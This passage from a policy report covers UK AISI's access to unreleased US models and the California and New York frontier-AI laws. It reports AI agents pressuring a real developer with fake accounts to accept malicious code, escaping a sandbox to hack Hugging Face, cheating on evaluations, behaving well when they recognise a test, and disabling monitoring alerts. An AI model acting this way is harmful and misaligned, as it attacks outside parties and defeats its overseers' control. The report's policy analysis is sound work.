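Even the policy's starting date is unclear. Some later reports treat the request as the reason Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic released that model more than three weeks before Politico's story. If the official was right that the policy applied to every new frontier model, it could have been in force by then. In that case, AISI may have been able to test Astra because the Americans had already finished reviewing it, or because they did not apply the policy as consistently as the official claimed.

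In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) linked the request to the models released on 22 September and called it AISI's second setback of the month. Those models were already on sale when the news broke, so AISI could have tested them as a customer. But it would have lost the chance to report problems before launch, and perhaps access to the versions with weaker safeguards that developers sometimes give testers.

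The security reason is serious, because a model unusually good at finding software flaws gives an advantage to whoever has it first, and each additional organisation that holds an unreleased model is another place someone might steal it from. But Britain runs much of the same software as the United States and has the same need to repair it early. AISI had also found weaknesses in American companies' safeguards that the companies then fixed. If the American review took up most of the time before a launch, AISI would have little or no time to look for more.

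The companies' nationality is a weaker reason for delay, because it has nothing to do with how dangerous a model is or how well AISI would protect it, and it would apply equally to every ally and every future model.

### The October reversal

On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had withdrawn the request. Developers could again give AISI early access without defying the White House. Reuters relayed the report but could not immediately get a response from Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

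In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), the Telegraph credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Narayan. It also said AISI had regained access to unreleased models from Google DeepMind, which the September reports had not mentioned. The original request may have been wider than Politico knew, or the Telegraph may have listed the main companies AISI works with.

Narayan did not soften his public position in return. In a speech on 12 October, he was to warn that frontier developers must improve their security and could not be left to regulate themselves. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that the companies could not stop a hostile country from stealing their models. If he is right, the American government had reason to worry that models could be stolen from developers as well as from foreign testers.

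Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. The request may have lasted longer. They treat access as restored, but they too rely on The Telegraph.

It is unclear from AISI's publications whether testing resumed. In late November, the newest posts AISI listed were from 26 October, and no post published after the reversal announced a pre-release test of a new Anthropic or OpenAI model. This is weak evidence that none took place, since AISI does not publish everything it does and often waits until after a launch. The reports are fairly strong evidence that Washington gave permission, but they do not show how much access the companies then gave.

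### AISI's August incident

In August, AISI disclosed a serious failure of its own. During a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

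AISI later described this as a supply-chain attack, in which the attacker plants harmful code in software that other people build into their own products. If the software's maintainer accepts the code, the harm can spread to many organisations that the attacker has never contacted. The tactic suits an AI agent that can write plausible code and hold several conversations at once.

The institute had already seen signs that agents might not stay within a test. In April it reported that an agent in a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to keep a program away from other systems, had worked out the institute's name and the identity of one of its operators despite AISI's first countermeasures. In July AISI reported cheating by models in all of its cyber evaluations. These findings showed that instructions and a supposedly sealed environment might not be enough to contain an agent, though they did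 not mean that an agent would attack strangers.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October it announced that it was restarting them, and described the security changes it had made and the work that remained.

Like Anthropic's model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed this behaviour. On 28 September AISI reported that it had attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. Simulations let testers study such attacks without exposing real developers to them, provided the model cannot escape the test environment.

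Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested and that newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that they disagreed about why. One explanation is better training. The other is that newer models more often recognise a test and behave well because of it, in which case their good results are weak evidence of how they would behave in ordinary use.

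Press reports do not attribute the American request to this incident, and the US official did not give it as a reason. Reuters mentioned a series of incidents as background to the White House's concerns about cyber risks, but did not present them as the reason for the request.

### A legal right of access

Anthropic broke no British law when it released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. A statute could require developers to submit a model for testing before offering it in Britain, with fines for those that refuse. AISI would then no longer depend on a company's goodwill or a minister's contacts in Washington. In November, the Commons business committee listed the lack of such a power among the gaps it found. The September request strengthened the committee's case, because goodwill had failed for reasons that had little to do with AISI's relationship with the companies.

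Enforcing the duty would be harder than writing it. Britain could fine a developer with offices or customers in the country, and Google DeepMind, headquartered in London, would find a British law difficult to ignore. Anthropic and OpenAI also do business in Britain, but their main operations are in the United States, where British inspectors have no authority. Britain's strongest penalty would be to ban a company from selling its models in the country. But British businesses had already lost access to such a model in June, and the government would be reluctant to put them through that again.

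A duty tied to sales would also have excluded Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was offering it only to American organisations. It could have covered Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model. Parliament could write a broader duty that applied to any developer with British customers, whether or not the model was for sale in Britain. That would cover models like Mythos 5.1, but it would also challenge American control over American products more directly.

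The value of a legal right of access depends on what is keeping the model from AISI. A reluctant company could no longer decline. A company facing an informal American request, as in September, could tell Washington that British law left it no choice. But if the US government issued a binding order like the one in June, a British law would probably not help. Anthropic obeyed that order despite disagreeing with it, and a British law could not protect the company from American penalties.

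Compulsion might also reduce the voluntary cooperation that AISI's 2025 work on safeguards relied on. A carefully drafted law could require companies to share internal tools and documents, but it would be hard to specify in advance everything a good tester might need. Parliament would also have to set security standards for AISI, since a government that compels companies to share dangerous models becomes partly responsible for containing them.

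Two measures before Parliament touch on these questions. The AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill might let ministers inspect foreign developers, depending on the regulations that follow. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, has also put forward a private member's bill that ControlAI, a campaign group, wrote. According to Jones, it would ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain and make the government monitor possible precursors. The ban would do little about models built in California.

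### Making AISI useful in other ways

Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that AISI should prepare for a time when it cannot count on privileged access. They want it to do more for Britain's AI assurance industry, the firms that check AI systems for customers and regulators. The government estimates that this industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030 with the right support. AISI could develop Inspect, its free testing software, into a standard tool for these firms. It could also help define what a firm must be able to do before it checks AI used in essential services such as power or water. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service, the national body that approves testing laboratories, could then certify the firms that qualify.

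Cavanaugh and Camilleri also want AISI to lead research on neglected problems. One is verification, which includes ways for countries or companies to check that others are keeping their promises about AI. Another is how to identify AI agents and trace what they have done. They think AISI could be an "honest broker" in this work because it belongs to neither AI superpower. They acknowledge that supporting the assurance industry would take AISI beyond its remit as a security research body, and that ministers would have to widen that remit. They also warn against spreading its technical staff across too many tasks.

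This is a sensible plan for keeping the institute valuable, and most of it needs no cooperation from the US government. But it would not replace early access, because ministers could not use a standard for checking AI in a power station to find out that a model due next month is much better at hacking into one. If the institute lost early access for long, its specialists would also know less about the newest models, and its advice to British firms would get worse.

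AISI can still help secure its access by doing work that companies find useful. It has tested the systems that frontier companies use to monitor their own models, and in October it published the technical practices it thinks those companies most urgently need. This kind of help gives a company a reason to keep sharing models, but it matters less to a government that wants its own officials to get access first.

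### Agreements with other countries

Britain also signed a memorandum with Australia on 25 May 2026. Under it, the two countries' institutes share information on frontier models, collaborate on evaluation methods and may exchange staff (UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*). Britain and Germany issued a joint statement on 30 June.

On 13 October Britain and Canada renewed their 2024 partnership. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says the two countries will regularly exchange information on new capabilities and evaluation methods, work on compatible security standards, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated tests. They may share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with Australia, New Zealand and the United States.

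The agreement with Norway, signed on 12 November, is broader and looser. It covers computing and defence as well as cooperation between AISI and AI Norway on testing and cyber security. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states that it creates no legal rights or obligations.

The dates give limited support to the idea that these agreements were a response to American pressure. The Australian memorandum came before the June ban, and the Canadian partnership renewed an older one. The Canadian agreement also relies on intelligence channels that include the United States.

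The agreements should help AISI compare methods and learn of new risks sooner. They cannot make up for lost access to American models, because the companies that make the leading models are based elsewhere. Sharing findings also would not shorten the wait if every allied institute were waiting for the same American review.

### International principles before a British bill

The British government has chosen to seek an international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI bill. Burnham told the UN General Assembly in September that AI would be central to Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. On 30 November he called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) calls the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact. It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks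 and beneficial uses. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill. A parliamentary committee had asked for such a bill in September.

There is a good argument for negotiating an agreement before passing a British law. Britain cannot force a company to disobey an American order, so dependable access to American models requires American consent. An agreement that accepted independent checks could make that consent easier to obtain. Passing a law first might also harm the talks, since the United States had already suspended its technology deal with Britain, partly over digital regulation.

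But the G20 includes the United States and China, and its members may settle for principles vague enough for everyone to accept. Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves, according to Butcher, although his administration told them in October to report security incidents. Even if the G20 strongly endorsed independent checks, a separate agreement with Washington or the companies would still have to set out which country's testers get access to a model, and when.

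Even without a G20 agreement, a domestic bill could at least bind reluctant companies and give them a legal basis for resisting informal pressure. If the government waits for the talks to finish, AISI may spend most of 2027 with the same voluntary access that failed in September.

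## California: from a vetoed bill to a law on frontier models

OpenAI, Anthropic and several other leading AI companies are based in California, so the state can regulate them far more easily than Britain can. Its legislature first tried in 2024 with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law that mostly requires companies to disclose how they deal with severe risks. In November 2026, after AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems that summer, his administration proposed much stronger rules, including some he had rejected in 2024.

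### The vetoed bill

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047. *California takes another crack at regulating AI* reports that the bill applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have required developers to test them for specific dangers. To be covered, a model also had to exceed a computing threshold of 10^26 (100 trillion trillion) arithmetic operations.

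Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety plan, and be able to shut down every copy the developer controlled. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a "critical harm", such as a chemical attack with mass casualties or a cyber attack on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. The bill would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Developers would also have needed an outside audit every year from 2026, and would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

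The attorney general could have sued developers that broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury or damage, the first penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model. Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* describes this legal liability and the shutdown requirement, popularly known as a "kill switch", as the vetoed bill's main features.

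Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, supported the bill, as did Elon Musk. Anthropic first asked for changes, then said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, along with many investors. Some critics feared that developers would stop releasing open-weight models because they might be held responsible for what others did with them. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that eight of California's members of Congress also wrote to Newsom and called the bill's concerns "hypothetical".

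Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He accepted that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost. He argued that a small, specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that a law that ignored such models could give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to large models even when people used them for simple, harmless tasks, and that it was not based on evidence about how the technology was developing.

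### What the experts recommended

After the veto, Newsom asked three experts to lead a study of how California should govern the most advanced models. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed SB 1047, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The resulting report, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues' *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, was published on 17 June 2025. It set out eight principles without endorsing any bill. Its motto, "trust but verify", meant that companies should publish what they know about their models' risks and that others should be able to check it.

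Several of the principles went into SB 53. The experts wanted companies to disclose more about their safety practices, and the law requires published safety frameworks and a report with each new model. It also includes versions of three other recommendations: a system for reporting harmful events, protection for whistleblowers, and thresholds that the state can revise as technology changes. The legislature copied some of the principles almost word for word into the law's opening findings.

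The legislature adopted less of the "verify" part. Bommasani and colleagues also recommended outside evaluation, with legal protection for researchers who test models in good faith. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and send the results to the attorney general, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill. The legislature dropped that requirement, and the final law only requires a company to say how it uses outside evaluators. It can say that it uses none.

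The three leaders of the study still welcomed the law, saying in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) that it "moves us towards" the principles they had outlined. That description is fair, because the law adopted most of their ideas on disclosure but few of their ideas on checking those disclosures.

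### Who SB 53 covers

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and the law took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

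WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025) notes that the computing threshold matches the one in President Biden's 2023 executive order and is ten times the European Union's. SB 1047 used the same threshold. Newsom had faulted that bill for ignoring smaller models, but the law he signed also leaves them out and exempts smaller companies from its main duties. These omissions are easier to defend in a disclosure law, since the companies it doesn't cover avoid paperwork rather than a ban on dangerous releases. The legislature also acknowledged that smaller companies' models might become dangerous and need further legislation.

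The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can change them. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. However, SB 53's fines apply only to large developers.

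### Safety frameworks and model reports

Most of the law concerns "catastrophic risk", which it defines narrowly. A single incident must be capable of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute to the incident by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyber attack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A cyber attack in which a criminal closely directs the model may therefore fall outside the definition, however much damage it does.

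A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it handles these risks. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a significant change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

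SB 53 lets companies set their own limits. A cautious framework or a fairly permissive one could satisfy the law if it covered the required subjects. But the company must follow its framework, and the attorney general can seek a fine if it does not. Before SB 53, a developer could abandon a voluntary safety commitment without breaking any law specific to AI. A developer can still weaken its framework, but it must do so publicly and give its reasons.

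When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and any part outside evaluators played. It can include these in the technical document, often called a system card, that developers already publish with a new model. Companies may remove trade secrets and details that could endanger security, but they must describe the kind of information removed and keep the full version for five years. European law requires more detailed plans, but companies send those privately to a regulator, according to Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*.

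### Incident reports and internal use

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state agency that coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires. They must report the theft of a model's weights, tampering with the weights, or a loss of control over a model if any of these kills or injures someone. They must also report any harm from a catastrophic risk that comes about. Finally, they must report a model that deceives them to get round their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

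California's law requires reports in cases of physical harm, and a loss of more than $1 billion could also count. The rule on deception requires no harm, and Wiener's office called that rule a world first. ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* comes close but describes the law as requiring reports only in cases of physical harm.

A developer normally has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to OES. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Members of the public can also report incidents to OES. SB 53 lets OES accept an equivalent federal reporting standard in place of its own. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

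A model can cause harm before release if its developer uses it to write software or run experiments. SB 53 therefore requires large developers to send OES a confidential summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries may be the most valuable part of the law for the state, because they can reveal problems with models the public does not yet know exist. But a summary covers only what the company looked for and chose to include, and the law gives OES no power to inspect the model.

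### Whistleblowers, fines and enforcement

SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that reporting a danger contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

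These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer elsewhere in the company who discovers a hidden problem does not qualify, and neither does a contractor, though an earlier draft had included contractors. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) mainly criticizes the late amendments that narrowed eligibility. "Illusion" is too strong, since other employees keep their general right under California law to report illegal conduct. But some dangers are legal, and SB 53 protects only employees in those safety roles when they report a danger.

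Only the attorney general can seek fines under SB 53, which depend on the severity of the violation and can reach $1 million for each one. Lawmakers had earlier considered a maximum of $10 million. For a company with revenue above $500 million, $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue, so bad publicity may deter it more than the fine. SB 53 also creates no new liability for harm that a model causes, which is a large retreat from SB 1047.

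OES reviews developers' incident reports and may pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. From 2027 it must publish an annual summary that does not identify companies, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. SB 53 cancels any city or county rule on frontier developers' catastrophic risks adopted since the start of 2025. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, therefore cannot adopt its own rules on these risks.

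### The first year

The leading developers had begun publishing safety frameworks voluntarily before SB 53, as the legislature acknowledged in the law. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the California law in December 2025. The first year's documents therefore mostly continued existing practice, but companies could now face fines for breaking their own rules.

Much less is known about incidents. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and OES does not have to publish its first summary until 2027. No fine under SB 53 was publicly known by early December 2026, but this does not show that every company complied, because the state has no routine way to check.

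The most serious known incident exposed a gap in the law. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its AI agents had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agent used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

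State officials said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a mandatory report, as Pho describes. Nobody was hurt, and there was no sign of damage approaching $1 billion. The rule on deception might have applied if the agent had deceived OpenAI to escape its controls and OpenAI had concluded that this materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. But the office of Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether the law required a report of this or any other incident that year, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026).

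Either reading is a problem for the law. An AI agent had attacked another company without human direction. An incident system should collect warnings like this, but the public learned of the attack because OpenAI chose to announce it. According to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026), OpenAI asked California in August to amend SB 53 and expand its safeguards. Maginative lists OpenAI among the companies that had lobbied against the law a year earlier.

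The attorney general, Rob Bonta, instead used older laws to sue OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. He alleged that the company had created a public nuisance by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and had made deceptive promises about safety. He wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from them. These remedies go well beyond the fines in SB 53, which expressly preserves such claims.

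Bonta also accused OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that, according to the complaint, the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it had published detailed technical reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the dispute yet.

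Bonta wrote in the complaint that in October OpenAI reported finding that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This is closer to SB 53's rule on deception than the Hugging Face attack was. Whether OpenAI had to report it to OES depends on whether an agent had actually deceived the company in this way and how much the risk had grown. OpenAI is the first to judge both.

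On 10 November, the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a long study of how to put the law into practice. It presents SB 53 as an answer to a dilemma: a government that regulates early may entrench bad rules, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. The study's solution is to make companies produce evidence now, which governments can use to write better rules later.

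Ziosi and colleagues identify three choices that California will find difficult. The first is which companies to cover, since a fixed computing threshold may soon catch the wrong ones. The second is how much detail to demand in a safety framework, because a vague one is hard to enforce and a very detailed one may soon be obsolete. The third is how to sort incident reports so that officials notice an urgent one among many that are trivial or incomplete. They add that California needs more capable outside evaluators, fuller information on serious incidents, and a response to AI that automates AI research.

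The study is sympathetic to the law, and its contributors were closely connected to it. Cuéllar, who had co-led the 2025 expert report, helped write the study before moving to Anthropic, and another contributor now works at OES. Their account of the practical difficulties is therefore well informed, but it does not offer a sceptical view of the whole approach.

### The 2026 laws on AI auditors

Newsom signed two laws in 2026 that begin to add the checks SB 53 lacks. AB 1405, by Bauer-Kahan, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813, by State Senator Jerry McNerney, provides for "independent verification organisations" to assess AI systems for safety and risk.

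The committee analysis of SB 813 describes the scheme as it stood in July, before the final amendments. A new state commission would write two kinds of standard. A "minimum compliance standard" would help an auditor decide whether an AI system complied with California law. An "advanced safety standard" would describe a system that did substantially better than the law required. Only auditors with proven expertise could become verification organisations and judge systems against the advanced standard.

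The July version gave the commission seven members, including people from AI businesses, a university expert on AI safety, a workers' representative and the head of the state accountancy board. The accountancy seat reflects the bill's model, which was financial auditing. Investors rely on company accounts partly because licensed accountants check them against common standards and can lose their licences for doing the job badly. AI auditing had no such system, and business groups had objected in a letter on AB 1405 that the industry was "virtually non-existent", with no agreed procedures and no rules for auditors' conduct.

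Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. In July the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that California had repeatedly considered mandatory AI audits but never enacted them. SB 813 and AB 1405 prepare for such a requirement by establishing who could do the audits and what they should check. Until the legislature adds one, companies can decline to be audited, including those with something to hide.

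### The November 2026 proposals

On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety plans and speed up work on the two auditor laws. The order revived the "kill switch" from the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). He also appointed four advisers, two of whom had held senior or advisory technology posts in the Biden administration's science office and the US AI Safety Institute.

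The state published the resulting 85-page report on 18 November. It makes recommendations to the legislature, none of which is law. The table compares the main recommendations with SB 53, using the accounts in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) and Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026).

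| Subject | Law now (SB 53) | Proposal (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Large developers write their own frameworks | The state sets baseline standards for all AI developers |
| Outside testing | Developers disclose any they use | Compulsory during training, development and deployment |
| Incident reports | Usually within 15 days | Within 48 hours, for more kinds of incident |
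| Whistleblowers | Employees who work on critical safety risks | Contractors and former employees too |
| Emergency shutdown | No state power to order one | The state can order an immediate shutdown |
| AI that designs its successors | No limit | The state can cap its development and use |

Under SB 53, a company decides what counts as safe enough and tells the public. The proposals would have the state set the minimum and an approved outsider check that the company met it. Developers of large systems would have to show that they could shut their models down, and the state could order a shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system.

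The limit on AI that designs its successors concerns recursive self-improvement, in which a model creates a more capable model without human input, and that model creates another. Each step could be faster than the last, leaving people little time to notice a fault or stop the process. The panel also wants companies to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, which would give the state an early measure of how far the process had gone.

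Accounts of this proposal differ. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised the report for including a ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The governor's office describes a power to impose a cap, which the state might never use. Any bill would also have to define recursive self-improvement carefully, because developers already use AI to write code and run experiments, and it is hard to say when a model has designed its successor rather than helped people design it.

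Xavier Becerra, who succeeds Newsom in January 2027, promised to work quickly with the legislature on incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". Anthropic said it was encouraged by the discussion of independent evaluation. On 1 December Newsom said he would issue another executive order the following week, to prepare agencies for bills the legislature had not yet passed, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Plans Executive Order to Fast-Track AI Safety Laws* (2026). He has defended the 2024 veto as "the right decision at the time". That position is reasonable given the evidence he had, but SB 1047's annual audits and 72-hour reports would have helped the state in 2026.

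### Objections and replies

Critics of SB 53 who want stronger rules object that it relies on companies to describe their own behaviour. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation made this case in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom himself said the law "does a little, not enough".

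Defenders reply that disclosure suits a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for this reason. A published framework also gives employees, journalists and prosecutors something specific to compare with a company's conduct, and the company can be fined for a false statement about it.

This was a good argument for passing SB 53 in 2025, but it is a weaker one for leaving the law unchanged. The case for disclosure depends on the state getting useful evidence, and SB 53 apparently did not require a report of the year's best-known incident. The proposals on outside testing and broader incident reporting would address this problem.

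Industry groups worry more about cost. Companies must pay staff to write frameworks, prepare reports and respond to regulators, and the burden grows if states set different requirements. This objection is fairly weak for SB 53, because its main duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million. Most of these companies already published similar documents, and they can reuse their system cards. Bommasani and colleagues also urged states to harmonise their rules to keep compliance costs down.

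The objection is stronger against the November proposals. Testing at every stage of development would take time and money, and might delay a release while competitors elsewhere went ahead. The governor's office says that baseline standards should apply to all AI developers, which could include start-ups that SB 53 was written to exclude. The panel also suggests a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund CalCompute, a public computing service for researchers and others, which SB 53 planned but did not fund. The legislature could limit the expense and delay by requiring the most demanding tests only for the most capable models.

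The state's limited expertise is a harder problem. California has no public body comparable to AISI. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that no seven commissioners could understand AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field well enough to set standards for all of them. It preferred established standards organisations, which bring together thousands of specialists over many years. It also complained that SB 813 was unclear about whether the commission's standards would go through the normal public rulemaking process.

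The July version of SB 813 met part of this objection by requiring the commission to set up working groups and allowing it to adapt existing standards. The state could also leave most of the testing to private auditors, so that its own staff would only judge whether the auditors were competent. But auditors who depend on AI companies for work may hesitate to offend them. Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a state senate hearing in October that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The panel therefore suggests that state officials might assign auditors to companies, and that the state should be able to revoke the licence of any auditor that loses its independence.

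An emergency shutdown order would be the hardest test of the state's expertise, because officials might have only hours to decide. Acting on a false alarm could cut off a service that hospitals and businesses relied on, while waiting for certainty could give an agent time to copy itself to computers outside the developer's control, where an order to the developer could no longer stop it. Limiting the power to cases where a company has refused to act would reduce the risk of a needless shutdown, but the state would still need people who could quickly judge whether the danger was real without relying on the company.

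## New York and Illinois: copying and extending California's law

New York and Illinois have each passed a law that repeats most of SB 53, often word for word. Both give developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident and set a higher maximum fine for repeat violations. Illinois also requires the annual outside audit that California's legislature dropped. Most of the new duties begin on 1 January 2027.

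### The bill New York passed first

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores sponsored it. Their first version was closer to the bill Newsom had vetoed. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing and would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a law firm alert, puts the threshold for such harm at 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers would have had to publish a safety plan with sensitive parts removed, and the attorney general could have read the full version, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute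 Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Fines could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had unusual power to change the bill. MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains that, by custom, the legislature does not send a bill to the governor until she asks for it. So she could wait until December and bargain in the meantime. A New York governor can also sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will pass agreed changes, known as chapter amendments, the following year.

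Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, a week after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). In a memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and said the legislature had agreed to clarify it. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* advised companies on the negotiated version rather than the text she had signed. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

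The second bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, makes the amendments by repealing the original article and replacing it with one based on SB 53. It drops the ban on unreasonably risky releases and cuts the maximum fines to a tenth of what they were. It takes its definitions and some of its opening legislative findings from California's law. It is stricter than the original in one respect, because catastrophic risk now starts at harm to more than 50 people instead of 100.

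The sponsors still called the result an enormous win. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, they said technology lobbyists and investors had spent millions trying to defeat or weaken the bill. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, was also pleased, because matching California's law would reduce "patchwork policy" for companies operating in several states.

### What New York requires from January 2027

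Like California, New York requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report on each new model, and send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use. The frameworks must cover the same ten subjects in both states, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes them as identical, but New York's wording is slightly more demanding. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject in New York, while in California it must describe how it "approaches" each one. A vague framework acceptable in California might therefore fail in New York.

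New York left out California's special protections for whistleblowers, so employees there have to rely on the state's general employment law.

A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. Without the second condition, a company could delay its report by putting off a formal decision. As in California, the developer must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

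The Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, administers the law through a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Unlike California's emergency services office, DIGIT can write rules to implement the whole law, and it may consider requiring companies to report or publish more than the law mandates. Large developers help fund the office, each paying a proportionate share.

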